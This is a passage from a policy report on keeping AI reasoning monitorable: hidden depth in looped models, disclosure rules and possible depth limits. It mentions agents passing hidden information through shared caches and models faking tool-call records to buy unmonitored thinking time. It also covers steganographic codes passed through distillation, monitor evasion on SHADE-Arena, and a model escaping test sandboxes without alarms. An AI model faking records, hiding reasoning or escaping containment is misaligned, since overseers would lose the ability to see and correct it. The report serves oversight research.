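Measuring depth can also miss hidden communication. Two agents that exchange parts of their KV caches could pass each other a lot of unreadable information while adding little depth. Redwood therefore wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate or store shared memories in anything other than text.

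### Who has acted on the advice

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) audits what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. All three fully reported how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought, which is close to what the Forum had asked for in its advice on evaluations. Each company got only a partial mark for outside access to raw reasoning and architecture details. Because a single mark covers both, a company could earn partial credit without revealing anything about its architecture.

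The companies' own statements are cautious. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying it would "generally seek" to share architecture information with external evaluators when that information is "highly relevant" to a risk assessment. Anthropic also warned of a high risk of leaks. Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators raw chains of thought to help bound a model's latent capabilities. Several developers have already shared internal models and raw reasoning with METR, an AI evaluation organisation, for a pilot risk assessment.

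No company appears to have published the kind of depth report Redwood describes. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 came eight days before Redwood's proposal and is much less detailed.

It is harder to say whether anyone has followed the Forum's advice on architecture. OpenAI reportedly adopted loops but limited them to keep the chain of thought legible, and supporters and critics could disagree about whether that complies with the advice. The UK institute has at least acted on its own advice about measurement. Taylor and colleagues write in their December report that the institute has tracked the relevant properties in its pre-deployment tests since May.

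### What a developer could fix

A developer who wanted to limit hidden depth could set rules for four parts of the design:

| Part of the design | Possible rule | Can someone check it before training? | Can a customer check it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop count | A maximum number of loops per token | Yes, for the planned setting | No; speed is a weak clue |
| Cache sharing | A separate cache slot for every loop | Yes, for the planned setting | No |
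| State carried between tokens | Only text returns to the early layers | Yes | No |
| Readable tokens | Each forward pass ends in one token or a short run of tokens | Yes | Only partly, if the raw reasoning is hidden |

The planned setting matters because developers can still change some of these choices after training. Huginn's loops can share cache slots without retraining, so an engineer could turn sharing on in a model that has already passed a check. *The Temporal Residual* shows that developers can also add feedback between tokens to a finished model, with further training. Any check before training therefore needs a follow-up when the company changes how it runs the model.

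A customer can't confirm that a closed model follows any of these rules. More loops slow down each token, but so do a larger model and busier chips. An inspector with access to the code could check all four rules, and Redwood's interviews are a substitute for that access.

Carried state includes stored activations that a model reads back long after finishing an answer. Redwood Research considered exempting loops that take only one step per day or week, since fast loops are more worrying, but kept the slow ones in its main definition.

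A rule about readable tokens is the easiest to get around. Redwood considered limiting how much text a model may produce in one forward pass, and judged that a sentence seems fine but 10,000 tokens does not. But a model could do an enormous amount of work in one pass, save the results in its cache, and read them out over the next several thousand passes with very little computation. It would still emit only one token per pass, even though it did nearly all its reasoning before the first token.

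One fix Redwood suggests is to cap the computation for any token at a fixed multiple of the average. With a multiple of four, a model that averages 60 layers per token could run up to 240 on a hard token. But a model that ran 240 layers on every token would also comply, because its average would be 240. The cap only prevents computation from varying too much between tokens, so it would have to be combined with a limit on depth.

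### How low would a limit have to be?

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes AI safety researcher Fabien Roger's proposed definition of an AI system that relies mainly on text. A system meets the definition if information never travels through more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words or word pieces. At least some people must be able to understand the text, but it doesn't have to be a faithful account of the reasoning. Roger wrote the definition to make a forecast precise, not to set a safety limit.

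Roger puts one forward pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so the threshold allows 250 passes in a row. Redwood counts in much smaller steps. GPT-3 has 96 layers, 12,288 numbers per token and a context window of 2,048 tokens, so Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives it a depth of 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. Roger's threshold is therefore about 250 × 8,064, or 2 million, in Redwood's units.

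The table shows how many times the 60-layer example model, with a depth of 5,160, could run all its layers between readable tokens under different limits:

| Possible limit | NLS depth | Complete runs of the 60-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Twice GPT-4's depth, if GPT-4 matched the example model | 10,320 | 2 |
| The ceiling for open models with a written chain of thought | 17,000 | 3 |
| Twice that ceiling | 34,000 | 6 |
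| Roger's threshold | 2,000,000 | 390 |

Roger's threshold rules out only very long hidden chains. It would allow Huginn at 64 loops, DiffusionGemma at 48 denoising steps, and even the 60-layer model carrying hidden state from token to token for several hundred tokens.

Geoffrey Irving argues that a depth limit achieves little unless it is very low, and circuit-complexity experts agree. He calls a limit that allows hundreds of layers between consecutive tokens a "fake bound", and compares it to a company saying that it monitors the chain of thought but giving no error rates.

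A limit of several hundred layers would not prove that a model is unable to plan something harmful. In route-finding, for example, the doubling method described earlier needs only 20 rounds for a network of over a million points. If each round took five layers, 100 layers would be deep enough, though no practical model would be wide enough to use this method on such a network. At such depths, a model's width or training is more likely than its depth to stop it from solving a problem.

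A model's depth figure guarantees nothing, but an increase can still be a warning sign. Gould and colleagues' 1.3-fold rule associates a doubling of depth with a no-CoT time horizon roughly six times as long. The rule may well overstate the effect of loops, but Redwood still considers depth a decent guide to how worrying a particular looped model is.

How much depth is dangerous also depends on what a model would need to work out unseen. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models faked tool calls, the records of commands an agent runs and the results it gets back. The post on Astra's architecture concludes that a model that can do this only has to work out how to fake the records, rather than plan a whole escape in one forward pass. The faked records could then give it time to think without a monitor watching.

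The post's author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a robust strategy of this kind, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. The author also cites Joey Yudelson's rough calculation that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test in which models attempt hidden side tasks. Nobody has tested either estimate by building deeper models.

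There is so little evidence about the depth at which danger starts that depth seems more useful as a trigger for testing than as a fixed limit. Redwood suggests an extra review whenever a new method significantly increases the depth of a near-frontier model. To detect such increases, a company would need to compare each model with its predecessor and not just with GPT-4.

Davies and Bearman summarize a proposal by Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah, a co-author of Google DeepMind's depth paper. Companies would commit to transparent architectures, or regulators might require them. A developer who moved away from written reasoning would have to show that the change had not made its models harder to monitor.

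### The adjustable loop

A developer may be able to deepen a looped model after release. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood's proposal, welcomed Pachocki's statement but pointed out that it would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up.

Suppose the 60-layer model repeats its middle 40 layers and is released with the loop count set to two. Each token goes through 10 + 2 × 40 + 10 = 100 layers, for a depth of 8,600. With eight loops and the same weights, each token goes through 340 layers, and the depth is 29,240. A reported depth of 8,600 would be accurate at release but would no longer be correct if someone changed the loop count.

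Training largely determines whether the higher setting is useful, as the contrast between Huginn and Ouro showed. Developers can't deepen an ordinary model by raising a setting. The post on Astra's architecture treats looped and ordinary models of equal maximum depth as equally worrying, but its author worries more about looping as a trend, because a developer could do all the training with few loops, which takes less compute, and raise the number later with little or no fine-tuning.

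Greenblatt wants to know three things about Astra:

- whether OpenAI could readily run it at much greater depth and get better performance, perhaps after a tiny amount of fine-tuning
- whether its hidden reasoning ability is above the existing trend
- whether the design makes it natural to add far more depth in a future training run

Readers can't answer any of these questions from OpenAI's ratio. Redwood Research thinks it would be informative to know both the greatest depth used in practice and the greatest depth a company could readily use with good performance. For a model with an adjustable loop, the second figure matters at least as much as the first, because it shows how much depth the company could start using at short notice.

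To settle the first question, a developer could publish the loop counts it used in training, along with the model's benchmark scores and no-CoT time horizon at each loop count, including counts well above the one it ships. It would then repeat the tests after briefly fine-tuning the model at the higher counts, and a third party would check the results. If performance stopped improving just above the shipped count even after fine-tuning, raising the count would achieve little. If performance kept improving, the developer should report the higher count as the model's depth.

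The same tests would show how far hidden reasoning had moved from the trend. They would be less informative about future training runs, because a new model could learn to use loops that the tested model can't. To address future runs, Redwood proposes that companies disclose roughly what share of their research computing and how many researchers they devote to such architectures.

### What it costs to stay shallow

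No one has published how much performance a leading model would lose by avoiding hidden depth, but smaller experiments give some idea. The full-bandwidth transformer scored up to 3.6 percentage points higher with its feedback switched on, and a developer who ruled out carried state would give up similar gains.

A commentator quoted in the post on Astra's architecture cites a result in which looping a model, by running the same block twice, made it perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. At that ratio, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. The commentator uses 1.38 only as an example and expects the true figure to be between 1.3 and 1.7.

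Looping mainly saves memory. If the repeated block makes up nearly all of the model, looping it doubles the computation per token, while an ordinary model with 1.38 times the parameters needs only 1.38 times the computation. The looped model therefore does about 45% more computation for the same performance. It is also twice as deep as before, whereas the larger ordinary model would be only about 8% deeper if it followed the fourth-root pattern in open models. On these figures, a developer with enough memory could save computation by using the larger ordinary model, which would also be shallower than the looped one.

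OpenAI has measured a related trade-off. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation when it runs. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". The comparison was between models of different sizes, so it doesn't show what developers would give up by avoiding loops, but it does show that they can sometimes get a more monitorable model by using more computing power.

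Whether companies accept the "monitorability tax", meaning what they give up to keep a model's reasoning readable, depends partly on their rivals. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem in which everyone might benefit from monitorable architectures, but each company fears that others will overtake it. In their view, the size of the tax determines whether voluntary agreements are enough or whether national policy or international agreements are needed. They recommend that governments prepare ways to verify compliance in either case.

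In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one co-author was less confident than at the start of the project but still leaned towards preserving readable reasoning. The co-author saw a real risk that trying to preserve it would backfire, and wanted researchers to find out how large the efficiency gains from latent reasoning are likely to be.

Public criticism is a weak substitute for an agreement. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI's disclosures about Astra drew heavy scrutiny, but that OpenAI released the model anyway. Shared reporting might help more, because each company could see whether its competitors were accepting the same burdens.

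Giving up readable reasoning would also force developers to rely more on monitors that check only a model's actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that the UK institute tested such a monitor by telling models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach and do. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the institute used a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

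### What a depth limit would miss

A company could use distillation to get around a depth limit. It could keep a deep model for internal use, train a shallow one on text the deep model generates, and sell only the shallow one.

Steganography, or hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, is the skill that most concerns Sheffield and colleagues. A shallow model might never develop a workable code while monitors were reading its reasoning, but a deep model could develop one unseen and pass it on through examples. Nobody has demonstrated this transfer from a deep latent-reasoning model. Redwood's reports would include the deep model because they cover internal models, but outsiders would not know that the company had used it to train the shallow one unless the company disclosed this separately.

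A depth limit also doesn't stop models from making better use of the layers they have. By the 1.3-fold rule, preventing a doubling of depth would avoid about 2.6 doublings of the no-CoT time horizon. If the horizon kept doubling once a year, as it did before Astra, ordinary progress would make up the difference in about 2.6 years, or sooner if the rule overstates the effect of depth.

For this reason Redwood Research proposes a measure of ability that companies could report alongside depth or instead of it. Companies would use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to measure how much a new method improves a model with and without a chain of thought. They would then compare the two gains with the historical trend, in which the two scores have tended to rise together. An unusually large gain without a chain of thought would suggest that the method favours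 hidden reasoning, whether or not it adds depth.
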